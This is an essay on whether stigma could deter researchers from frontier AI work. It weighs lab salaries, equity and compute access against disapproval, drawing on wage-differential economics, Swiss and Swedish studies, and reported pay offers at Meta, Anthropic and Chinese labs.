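# How Pay, Equity and Access to Compute Weigh against Stigma in AI Research Careers

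## What a researcher gives up by refusing, and what stigma would have to outweigh

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several of these labs aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. Governments could restrict the work by law, but some people hope stigma will limit it instead. If respectable researchers came to refuse to build uncontrollable superintelligence, the labs might run short of the people they need. How far stigma could go depends partly on what researchers would give up by refusing. Frontier labs offer very high salaries, shares in the company, and computing power that few other employers own.

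The 2023 essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues at length that lost jobs, ugly uses of AI and fear of catastrophe will turn the public against AI researchers, many of whom will then move to other fields. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) The stigma it describes is extreme, with the public seeing the career as evil, landlords turning researchers away and spouses divorcing them. Mild disapproval can also change someone's mind, so stigma here means any disapproval a person faces from colleagues, friends or the public because of the work they do. Refusal means declining a job or project, or leaving an employer, because one objects to the work.

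### A choice between two offers

Suppose someone finishing a doctorate in machine learning has doubts about frontier work and has two offers, one of them an assistant professorship at a US university. *Faculty Salaries*, the Computing Research Association's survey of computing departments, puts the median nine-month salary for newly hired US assistant professors at $128,000 in 2025. If she finds grant money to pay herself at the same rate over the summer, she earns about $171,000. The median for newly hired postdocs is $63,004.

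Her other offer is from a frontier lab. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* advertises a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000, plus equity (shares, or rights to shares), for work on the stage of training in which a language model learns from enormous quantities of text. A later listing, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, has a range of $350,000 to $850,000. Even the bottom of the earlier range is twice what the university would pay her, including a full summer salary. The earlier advertisement's sample projects include spreading training jobs over thousands of chips, which she is unlikely to do at the university.

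Most new computer science PhDs never face this choice. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports a survey in which employers expected to pay them an average of $121,667, down 4.2% from the year before. Most do go into industry, which employed 61.4% of new US doctorates with known jobs in 2025, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*. But an ordinary industry job pays far less than the frontier offer, and the hope that stigma will lead researchers to refuse concerns the few who receive such an offer.

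For this graduate, the university post is the outside option, meaning the best position she could take instead of the one she refuses. By refusing, she gives up pay, equity and research opportunities, and faces any legal or political penalty that follows.

### Four ways to refuse

A researcher can refuse in several ways. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises *New York Magazine* interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them recalled thinking that he did not want to take part, so he would resign and then probably tell people, but he had no idea what he would do after that. Resigning and telling people are separate decisions with separate consequences, as are two earlier ones, turning down the job and turning down a particular piece of work.

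| Way of refusing | Pay and equity | Compute and research | Legal or political penalty | Stigma avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not joining | The whole gap between the offer and the outside option | Never gains access | Usually none | All of it |
| Declining a project | Nothing if the employer agrees; future pay and unvested equity if it dismisses her | Loses the project, perhaps later ones | Seldom any | Little, since outsiders see only the employer's name |
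| Leaving quietly | Future pay and unvested equity | Loses access | Possible loss of a work visa | Disapproval of future work, though not of past work |
| Leaving in public | The same, and sometimes vested equity and later job offers too | Loses access | Visa, and legal claims over what she says | Most of it, perhaps with some praise |

A researcher who declines a project sometimes loses little, but being dismissed for it would mean losing everything they would give up by leaving, all at once. The expected loss therefore depends on how likely the employer is to dismiss them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes of a Cambridge course, has a section on the threat of dismissal, followed by one headed "What's your price?" It is also unclear how much such a refusal achieves. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that people who join a lab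 for safety research and refuse to work on capabilities, meaning on making the models more powerful, still help further scaling, because most safety work in the labs enables or excuses it.

A researcher who leaves quietly still gives up any unvested equity, meaning equity that has been granted but is not yet the employee's own. Some also put their visas at risk. Nonresidents make up 57.2% of doctoral students in the US computer science programmes that CRA surveyed, and those who stay to work may depend on an employer's sponsorship.

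Refusing publicly can put more at risk than refusing privately. According to 虎嗅网, companies may let departing staff keep vested equity only if they agree in writing not to disparage the company, so keeping the right to criticise it could mean losing shares they already own. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) reports that organisers interviewed from across the computing industry also described personal risk and fear of retaliation when they openly opposed harmful technology. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios, as cited in Antonin's *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026).

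A norm of refusing lab jobs is harder to establish because researchers learn from the refusals they can see. The refusals that most influence their view of what respectable people do also require the greatest sacrifice. A graduate who turns down a lab for a university post gives up a great deal too, but nobody outside her own circle knows.

### The accounting

All of these considerations fit on one line. A person refuses when

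M + S > W + E + K + P

where the letters stand for the following:

- M: the weight of the person's own objection to doing the work
- S: the stigma they avoid by refusing
- W: the pay gap between the job and the outside option
- E: the equity they lose
- K: the value they place on the compute and research they lose
- P: any legal or political penalty

The right-hand side is the cost of refusal. Subtracting M from it gives the amount that stigma would have to outweigh, (W + E + K + P) − M. If that amount is negative, the person refuses without any pressure from others.

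Nobody has measured these quantities, and the inequality only organizes the considerations. Unlike W and E, M and S are not in dollars, and a researcher who says she would not do the job for a million dollars has given only a rough idea of how large they are together. A fair comparison also has to cover the same stretch of time for each term, because salary arrives every year, equity arrives over several years, and a reputation can last a whole career. The inequality does show the direction of an effect. For example, if pay at the labs rises and nothing else changes, fewer people refuse. P is close to zero for many AI researchers choosing a first job today, but it matters in any comparison with the physicists who declined nuclear weapons work after 1945.

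M measures a person's objection to doing the work themselves, so someone can think the technology extremely dangerous and still have a small M, or none. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. In the same post, he said he was joining the company because he thought that helping to shape the character of its model, Claude, might be the best way for him to reduce the danger. When Coxon resigned, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Surveys of how worried researchers are therefore give a poor guide to how many would refuse.

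Beliefs about replacement also affect M. A researcher who expects the lab to replace her within a month may feel that refusing changes nothing. Chiodo has been warning students about this argument since 2015, when he added a few words on employers' pressure to the end of a Cambridge lecture on the day of a careers fair. His notes now discuss it under a heading to the effect that someone else "might (or might not)" do the work.

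The two sides of the inequality are probably not independent. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a founder of deep learning, the method behind today's models, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, believing what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. In his case, K reduced M. Money could do the same. If it does, a large W + E both raises the cost of refusing and weakens the objection, and the researcher would notice only the first effect.

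### Why the alternative matters as much as the offer

W is the difference between the lab's offer and the outside option, so raising the outside option by $100,000 reduces what a researcher gives up by refusing exactly as much as cutting the lab's offer by $100,000. K is also a difference, so a university with its own large computing cluster would reduce what a researcher gives up even if no lab changed its terms.

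The 2023 essay on moral backlash relies heavily on researchers having good alternatives. It predicts that they would leave a stigmatised AI field because they could move to gaming, cybersecurity or cryptocurrency, which it describes as well paid, interesting and free of the stigma. This is doubtful for someone with a frontier offer. Such a person could surely earn more elsewhere than the $121,667 average for new doctorates, but the new job would have to make up for lost equity as well as salary, and satisfy someone who may have spent five years or more training to study neural networks. A good job in cybersecurity might close much of the gap in W without reducing K.

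What a researcher gives up by refusing also depends heavily on what people disapprove of. If the stigma falls on a single company, the outside option is a rival lab with similar pay and computing power, so the researcher gives up little and the work continues there. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only four months before he resigned, and Carlsmith wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt at some of its competitors. For a norm to slow the work, the disapproval has to cover frontier development at every lab. The only outside options are then beyond the frontier labs, where W, E and K are largest.

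### The people near the line

A change in stigma alters the decisions of researchers who are nearly indifferent between taking the job and refusing it. It doesn't affect those who would refuse at almost any salary, or those who would accept however much their friends disapproved.

The effect of a rise in disapproval depends on how many people are close to refusing, which the average opinion in the field doesn't show. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that of a hundred people with frontier offers, ten already refuse and forty never would. If thirty of the other fifty are just short of refusing, a slight rise in disapproval increases the number who refuse from ten to forty. If those fifty are spread out evenly, with most of them far from refusing, the same rise might add two or three. A pay rise for everyone moves all of them further from refusing and can cancel the effect.

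The little survey evidence available concerns military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers about three uses of AI. On a scale where −1 means "somewhat oppose", the average was −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and +0.5 for logistics, so objection evidently depends on the project. The survey also asked opponents of each use whether they would take action if their own organisation took it up. But respondents risk nothing by saying yes, and their answers cannot show how many are undecided enough for pay or disapproval to determine their choice.

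If thirty people visibly decline, the disapproval facing those who accept may grow, and some who were less inclined to refuse may follow. But when the most worried employees leave a lab, S can fall for those who remain, because they hear less disapproval at work. New recruits may also be harder to shame. The backlash essay observes that researchers in long-stigmatised fields such as behaviour genetics have become a self-selected, thick-skinned group. It treats AI researchers as vulnerable because they have had no such experience. That is plausible for the people in the field now, but less so for those who would join after the stigma took hold.

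### Disagreement over whether the work deserves stigma

Researchers and the people who advise them disagree about whether frontier work is wrong. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argues for that stigma, and *Several promising software engineers have asked me* describes helping with capabilities research as one of the worst mistakes a person can make. Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave, but he does not judge those who stay and grants that they have far more information and resources for doing good than outsiders do. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has taken a middle position. It says that some lab jobs could do a lot to reduce the risk of catastrophe, that others could do substantial harm, and that people should probably avoid certain roles altogether.

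Others see nothing to be ashamed of. Under the post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a commenter at OpenAI accepted that dangerous superintelligence may be the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of disaster in the next few decades were tiny and felt good about accelerating capabilities. The commenter opposed a pause because it would deprive people of the benefits of AI. *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*, a reply to the backlash argument, argues that stigma probably would not take hold firmly enough, since nuclear scientists and geneticists are not widely stigmatised and the short-term benefits of AI may be too attractive.

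How much a researcher gives up by refusing cannot settle this dispute. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who gives up a fortune may have misjudged the danger, and a researcher may be doing useful work even if he stays for the money.

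## How moral disapproval of a job turns into higher pay

The stigma of working at a frontier lab can raise the pay that researchers weigh against it. An employer that has trouble recruiting because people disapprove of its work can offer more money until enough recruits accept. If the employer can easily afford this, disapproval makes the work more expensive but hardly slows it.

A compensating wage differential is the extra pay an employer must offer because a job has a feature workers dislike, such as danger, night shifts or a bad name. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) quotes a passage from 1776 in which Adam Smith applied the idea to disreputable work. He thought actors, opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums partly because their talents were rare and partly because the public looked down on performing for money. If the prejudice faded,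 he expected more people to apply and competition to bring the pay down.

Rosen's *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987) is the standard modern account. Rosen's *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* describes the labour market as matching workers with different tastes to jobs with different features, so the theory predicts both who takes a job and what it pays.

### Who takes the job, and at what wage

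In the simple version that Schneider and his co-authors use, a worker accepts a job when

w − c − θI ≥ u

where the letters stand for the following:

- w: the wage
- c: the effort the job takes
- I: how immoral people think the job is
- θ: how much this worker minds doing immoral work
- u: the value of the worker's outside option

The lowest wage the worker will accept is therefore u + c + θI. When a job's reputation worsens, I rises, and so does the lowest acceptable wage of everyone who minds at all. Fewer people will work at the old wage, so the employer raises its offer until it has filled its posts. The people who accept are those with the lowest θ. For an AI researcher, θI covers both her own objection to the work and the stigma of doing it.

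Moral disapproval of a job can affect pay and hiring differently. Suppose an employer wants to hire four of ten equally good candidates, each of whom would take a morally unobjectionable job for $100,000, and must pay all four the same.

| How the ten candidates feel about the work | Pay needed to hire four | Who takes the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody minds | $100,000 | Any four |
| Everybody wants $30,000 extra | $130,000 | Any four |
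| Four do not mind, six want $90,000 extra | $100,000 | The four who do not mind |
| The extra demands run from nothing to $90,000 in steps of $10,000 | $130,000 | The four who mind least |

Suppose an employer needs to hire four of ten candidates. If four have no objection to the job, the employer can hire them without paying extra, even though the other six object strongly. A lab could lose every researcher with scruples in this way without its wage bill rising. If each candidate instead requires more extra pay than the last, the employer has to pay all four hires what the fourth requires. When that is an extra $30,000, the candidate with no objection receives it too, despite being willing to work without it.

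Some people admire the work or, like Carlsmith, hope to reduce the danger by doing it. They might accept less pay than they would for an ordinary job, and if there were enough of them, the premium would disappear.

### Wages in Switzerland and Sweden

Schneider and his colleagues tested whether disreputable industries pay more. They asked 177 Swiss university students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral, and compared the ratings with the wages of 32,638 people in the Swiss labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties, industry size and other factors, they found that an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more per hour.

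The economists had picked those industries themselves, so they repeated the analysis with 50 industries chosen by research assistants who didn't know the research question. The premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people. The industries expected to seem immoral included weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and credit granting. Such comparisons have a weakness, since lenders, for example, might well pay good salaries even if everyone admired them.

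Robert Frank's *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996) had reported a similar pattern of higher pay in professions and firms that people saw as less socially responsible. Schneider's team notes that such studies used narrower samples and did not measure how much individual workers cared about morality. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) counts Frank's study among observational research with mixed results.

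Compensating differentials are hard to measure for any unpleasant feature of a job. Brown (1980), in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, reviewed earlier estimates and found that they were fairly often insignificant or had the wrong sign. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes persistent credibility problems. One reason, according to Rosen (quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics*, 2012), is that able people tend to get jobs that are both better paid and more pleasant, so a plain comparison of wages understates the premium for bad jobs.

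The best recent data come from Sweden, where the armed forces tested conscripts' abilities. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) combined those scores with pay records for the whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Their main analysis covers men, because the scores are systematically available only for men. They asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 sectors, then compared similar workers in the same occupation and year. Workers in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8% less. The gap was about 13% in occupations that exist in nearly every sector, and about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of sector. Later wage growth did not make up the difference, and workers in the greener sectors did not have shorter hours.

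Most of this evidence concerns a discount for admired work, which need not equal the premium for disreputable work. In a test that comes closer to stigma, they used a database of bad news about companies' environmental, social and governance records and found that firms paid higher wages in years when such news appeared. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025), also working with Swedish records, found that job features other than pay contribute a lot to wage differences, and that the sorting of workers between firms is meaningful but imperfect. If moral sorting is similar, some people are doing jobs they object to.

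### Experiments on the moral feature alone

A laboratory experiment can vary the morality of a job while holding everything else constant. In the first of two experiments, Schneider and colleagues put 240 participants into markets of six, where they competed over 15 rounds for work as advisers. In the neutral version, an adviser recommended an option that earned the client money and added to a UNICEF donation for malaria treatments. In the immoral version, the adviser had to recommend the one option in ten that did the opposite and describe it as the best. After each round, everyone saw photographs of those who had worked.

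Pay for the neutral job settled near the predicted 2.90 Swiss francs. Pay for the immoral job averaged 2.58 francs more, and the gap widened over the rounds even though people who stayed out could see others earning money. Some of the immoral jobs still went unfilled despite the higher pay. Workers took fewer than four units of work a round on average, compared with six in the neutral markets.

Before the jobs were filled, participants in the experiment played a dice game in which they could lie for money at someone else's expense, and 27.5% did so. Those who lied got the immoral job 26.6 percentage points more often than the others, but had no such advantage in getting the neutral job.

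Anyone who refused the immoral job in that experiment might have been trying to protect the donation. A second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that reason by ensuring that four immoral jobs were always done, by a computer if no person wanted them. The job now involved sending Americans a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. A person who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the harm, but the computer never did. A participant who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and reduced the harm.

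The participants who had not lied in the dice game still declined to bid about a fifth of the time, compared with 3% for those who had. In the last five rounds the job paid 0.95 francs, nearly twice the 0.50 that purely selfish bidding would produce. Many people did not want the job even though the experiment ensured that someone else would do it if they declined.

A matching job that moved money to the gun-safety charity paid about the same as a neutral one, so participants demanded extra for work they thought wrong but gave no discount for work they thought good. Burbano found such a discount in two field experiments where people did not know they were being studied. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, she offered 434 workers a one-minute job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. Those workers would accept 14.0 cents on average, compared with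 15.8 for the rest, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. On Elance, a site for freelancers, 79 people bid for a data-entry job with a real start-up. Those who read that it aimed to be socially responsible bid $73.10 on average, and the others $130.59. The gap shrank to about $30 when she excluded extreme bids and controlled for differences between bidders.

A freelancer who has never met an employer has good reason to wonder whether it will pay. Burbano's follow-up questions on Mechanical Turk suggest that workers took the charity message as a sign that the company was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. They may therefore have accepted lower pay partly out of self-interest. Researchers need less of this reassurance from a well-known lab, so her percentages probably overstate how much the lab's moral reputation changes the pay they demand.

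### When the better-paid job also has the better equipment

Scientists accept lower pay for research conditions they like. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and looking for permanent jobs. Some had several offers, so he could compare the salaries different employers offered the same person. Firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average. The sample was small, but the result held when he left out academic jobs. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, because abler scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

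The graduate is choosing between $340,000 at a frontier lab and about $171,000 at a university. If the lab restricted what she published and she valued that freedom as much as Stern's biologists did, she would accept $255,000 from an otherwise identical employer that let her publish. The freedom to publish would be worth $85,000 to her, about half of the $169,000 gap, before she considered equity or compute.

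Access to compute could raise or lower a researcher's salary. If she wants to work with it, the lab can pay her less, just as Stern's firms could pay scientists less if they let them publish. But in Stern's model, a firm whose scientists take part in open research may also learn of discoveries sooner and become more productive, and a scientist with other offers can bargain for a share of that gain. Pay therefore falls only if α > φβ, where α is the scientist's taste for the research, β is the firm's gain from it and φ is the share of that gain the scientist can claim.

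Chips also make a good researcher worth more to the lab. If she can claim enough of that value, the job with the best equipment is also the best paid, and turning it down means giving up both. A university can offset low pay with interesting work only if it offers research she would value as much as the lab's, and it often cannot do that for someone who wants to train very large models.

Access to compute also makes the effect of stigma hard to see in salaries. If disapproval leads a researcher to demand $200,000 more and access to compute leads her to accept $200,000 less, her pay is the same as if neither mattered.

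### A bill of $200 million

Suppose stigma leads each of 1,000 researchers at one company to demand $200,000 more a year. This would cost the company $200 million a year. Meta plans up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's October 2026 article "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree", and $200 million is about 0.14% of that. Salaries do not normally come out of a capital budget, but the comparison shows the scale. If each researcher demanded $2 million more, the total would still be only about 1.4%.

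An extra $200,000 is large compared with the premiums that economists have measured. The highest Swiss estimate, 14.8% for one standard deviation of perceived immorality, would add about $63,000 to a salary of $425,000. A lab that negotiates each offer separately could also pay the premium only to those who insist on it. The extra pay that stigma requires therefore looks too small to matter to the richest companies.

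The calculation assumes that everyone would take the job if the pay were high enough. In the first Swiss experiment, 21.5% of the participants who had not lied in the dice game never bid for the immoral job, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs, about 17 times the going rate for neutral work. Fifty francs is a small sum, and some of them might have bid for five million. But if 50 of the 1,000 researchers would refuse any sum, their refusal adds nothing to the wage bill. It slows the lab's research instead, by an amount that depends on how good the next 50 candidates are.

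The best workers may care most about how an employer behaves. In Burbano's study on Mechanical Turk, workers with perfect ratings normally asked for higher pay than others, but gave up most of that premium when they learned of the employer's charitable giving. Burbano did not test whether they would also be more likely than others to avoid a company with a bad reputation.

Reputation can affect recruitment before it affects pay. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) found in a field experiment that presenting a firm as socially responsible attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as a 36% wage increase. A bad reputation may similarly deter applicants. Schneider and colleagues cite reports that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the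 data of millions of users. They also note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris considered their recruitment difficulties serious enough to disclose to shareholders or regulators.

A researcher who works at a lab because the pay outweighs her doubts still has those doubts, and she knows what the lab is working on. If managers fear that she will disclose it, they may keep plans from her and from others who could have improved them. Staff who object together can also demand changes that no individual could get by asking for a higher salary.

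People outside the company who share this disapproval can vote for regulation or object to a data centre. Delaying 1% of Meta's planned construction would affect $1.45 billion of spending, seven times the hypothetical wage bill. These costs are harder to estimate than a wage premium, but they are the more plausible way for stigma to slow a company that can pay almost any salary.

### Whether high pay is a warning, or a corrupting influence

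Even if disreputable work pays more, a very large offer from a frontier lab is weak evidence that there is something wrong with the job. Smith gave two causes for the opera singer's pay, and rare talent alone would have made it high. Labs likewise compete for the few people who can make very expensive chips productive, and would pay them well even if the whole public approved. High pay is stronger evidence when the job needs no rare skill. If a tobacco wholesaler pays its bookkeeper well above what other wholesalers pay theirs, the stigma of tobacco is a likely reason.

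A large salary could increase the stigma. Friends may believe a researcher who says she joined a lab to make AI safer, but believe her less once they hear that she earns millions. Part of each pay rise would then compensate for disapproval that the pay itself had caused. But many people respect high earners, and a high salary may impress as many friends as it puts off.

The experiments give little support to the idea that high pay weakens people's moral motives as well as compensating them for doing work they object to. In the first, the pay gap between the immoral and neutral jobs grew over time, though it should have shrunk if seeing others earn money had weakened people's scruples. In the second, participants hired for the immoral job were 17 percentage points more likely to pay to reduce its harm than those hired for the good job were to pay to increase its benefit. The economists, who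 had predicted the opposite, cautiously suggest that better-paid people could more easily afford to behave well, or that people who had taken a bad job wanted to make up for it. Hedblom and colleagues found that wages and social responsibility reinforced each other in attracting and motivating workers, which also counts against the idea that pay weakens moral motives.

But the sums were small, and the Swiss participants completed all fifteen rounds in a single session. That is too short a time to show whether a salary people depend on can gradually weaken their objections, as Bengio's love of his research weakened his.

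## What frontier labs pay, and how the offers are set

Frontier labs pay some researchers millions of dollars because training a model is so expensive that a researcher who makes it slightly cheaper can save enough to cover their salary, and because very few people have ever trained a large model. Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* suggests that perhaps a few hundred people can currently build frontier systems at scale.

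### What one researcher is worth to a lab

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on compute, and a new researcher finds a way to train equally good models with 2% less of it. She saves the lab $20 million a year, so it could pay her $5 million and still keep most of the savings. A lab with ten times the compute would save $200 million from the same idea. The most a lab can sensibly offer therefore grows with its compute budget, even if researchers get no better at their jobs.

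虎嗅网 reports similar reasoning from recruiters, who say that training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million and that one excellent researcher may save about $10 million worth of compute. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* quotes Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, as saying that a single experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million) and that a top researcher can help a company avoid a lot of futile training.

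Hiring from a rival also weakens the rival. If the lab thinks taking this researcher from a competitor is worth another $10 million a year, it can bid up to $30 million for her. Her current employer has a similar reason to keep her. How much of that value she receives depends on who else is bidding. If only one lab wants her, it only has to beat her next-best job. If two want her, they raise their offers until one drops out, and she gets roughly the most the losing lab was willing to pay. Another rich bidder can therefore raise pay across the field even if no one becomes more productive.

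This calculation is rough, because a lab can't know in advance whether a recruit will find the 2%, and her past successes may owe a lot to colleagues who stay behind. It also depends on the chip budget. According to 虎嗅网, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and were relying more on borrowing to do it. If lenders pulled back, pay would probably fall, and a researcher would give up less money by refusing an offer. Yang expects the shortage of AI talent to ease over the next five years anyway, except at the very top.

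### Meta's bidding since summer 2025

In summer 2025 Meta tried to staff a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with researchers from its competitors. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes packages of as much as $300 million over four years. While other companies relied on stock options that vested over many years, Meta offered large cash bonuses and compensated people for the equity they would forfeit by leaving their employers.

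Much of the argument at the time was about a supposed signing bonus of $100 million. 虎嗅网 recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and quite cheap compared with the value a researcher creates. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Wired reported that $100 million was the total for the first year of a larger deal. Stone's denial is compatible with this, since first-year pay could total $100 million without any single bonus of that size.

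Reporters attached figures to several named people:

- **Matt Deitke**, a 24-year-old at an AI startup. Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* (2025) relays the New York Times, which reported a first offer of $125 million in cash and stock. Meta then raised it to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of that coming early.
- **Ruoming Pang**, who oversaw AI models at Apple. Bloomberg reported a package of hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, which Apple declined to match.
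- **Andrew Tulloch**, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that he turned down a package including bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later.
- **Alexandr Wang**, the founder of Scale AI, who now leads Meta's AI work. Mealha cites allegedly leaked documents that give him a $1 million salary, bonuses of several million, and $100 million to $150 million in equity vesting over five years.

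These are press reports, mostly of offers, and an offer can differ a lot from what someone eventually receives. Such sums were unusual even among Meta's recruits. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers who had joined from other companies. Ten of them came from OpenAI, and Meta had offered none of those ten $300 million.

In response, OpenAI let new employees' options vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The bidding continued into 2026. By April, Meta had hired a fifth founding member of Thinking Machines, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026). In June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.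 Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan (2026), for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, that Meta and Microsoft were luring people with cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic attracted them with stock they could acquire before it was listed.

### What most researchers are offered

Zeki Data, whose figures Nolan reports, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. Meta's 16 recruits would be fewer than one in a thousand of them. The pay of the other 20,000 or so is what matters for a norm of refusal, and advertised pay is the best evidence of it.

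| Level | What employers advertise | What the press reports |
|---|---|---|
| New PhD | Base salary from $340,000 for a research engineer at Anthropic, plus equity | $350,000 to $500,000 in total for new hires at top AI and trading firms |
| Experienced researcher or engineer | Base salary of up to $850,000 for a research engineer at Anthropic, and $320,000 to $405,000 for a staff software engineer, plus equity | Retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million at OpenAI |
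| Best-known names | Nothing | $100 million to $300 million over several years |

*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives the range for staff engineers. The press figure for new hires is less reliable because reports disagree about which employers it covers. *월가·실리콘밸리 '수학천재' 영입전…신입 연봉 100만달러 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report, applies it to both AI companies and trading firms, but *硅谷与华尔街争抢20多岁数学天才* (红星新闻, 2026), a Chinese article on the same competition, applies it only to trading firms. Equity could easily be worth more than any of these salaries.

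Pay in AI was high long before Meta's hiring spree. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, and says top pay in the field had reached $500,000 by 2017.

Anthropic sets its offers differently from Meta. A source told Axios that the company has a standard process for pay and does not negotiate (*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, 2026). If so, Anthropic can't win over a candidate who has moral doubts by offering her an extra $200,000. It would have to raise pay for everyone at her level or do without her.

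Few new graduates get an offer from a frontier lab. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes an Anthropic report that juniors' share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and October 2026. The number of junior hires fell less steeply because Anthropic was growing fast, but a student who turns down an offer still can't count on getting another.

### Pay in China

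The most sought-after researchers in China are paid less than Meta's largest offers, but as much as or more than ordinary pay at American labs. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites recruiters' figures from the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. At ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, model-training specialists with three to five years' experience routinely get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year in cash and equity. A competitive offer to hire away a senior DeepSeek researcher starts at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). Pay began to jump in late 2025, when a large technology company offered engineers at model startups triple their salaries and the startups raised pay to keep them.

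For new PhDs from leading universities, 虎嗅网 reports a recruiter's figures of 2 to 3 million yuan (very roughly $300,000) for an ordinary candidate and 8 to 9 million yuan (very roughly $1.2 million) for the best. It warns that no company has confirmed these figures. The founder of an AI startup told Yicai Global the figure was several million yuan.

Stigma comes mostly from the people around a researcher, so disapproval at Stanford has little effect on S, the stigma avoided by refusing, for a researcher in Beijing. She would still give up about as much by refusing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that the US and China lead all other countries in training and recruiting the best AI researchers, and that their lead is growing. A norm confined to one of the two would leave the other free to continue, and would give labs in the first country more reason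 to recruit abroad.

However, a recruiter told Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. A norm among their senior staff would cover most of the frontier work, if such a norm could form. Smaller centres would matter more if the big two became harder places to recruit. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports salaries of 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus options. It says researchers there also choose employers for the research problems, colleagues and computing resources they offer.

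### Refusing and staying rich

Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, compete with frontier labs and universities for many of the same people. Amann (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* that some new graduates and PhDs were getting million-dollar deals from these firms. 红星新闻 quotes a headhunter who had seen $1.5 million for an entry-level job.

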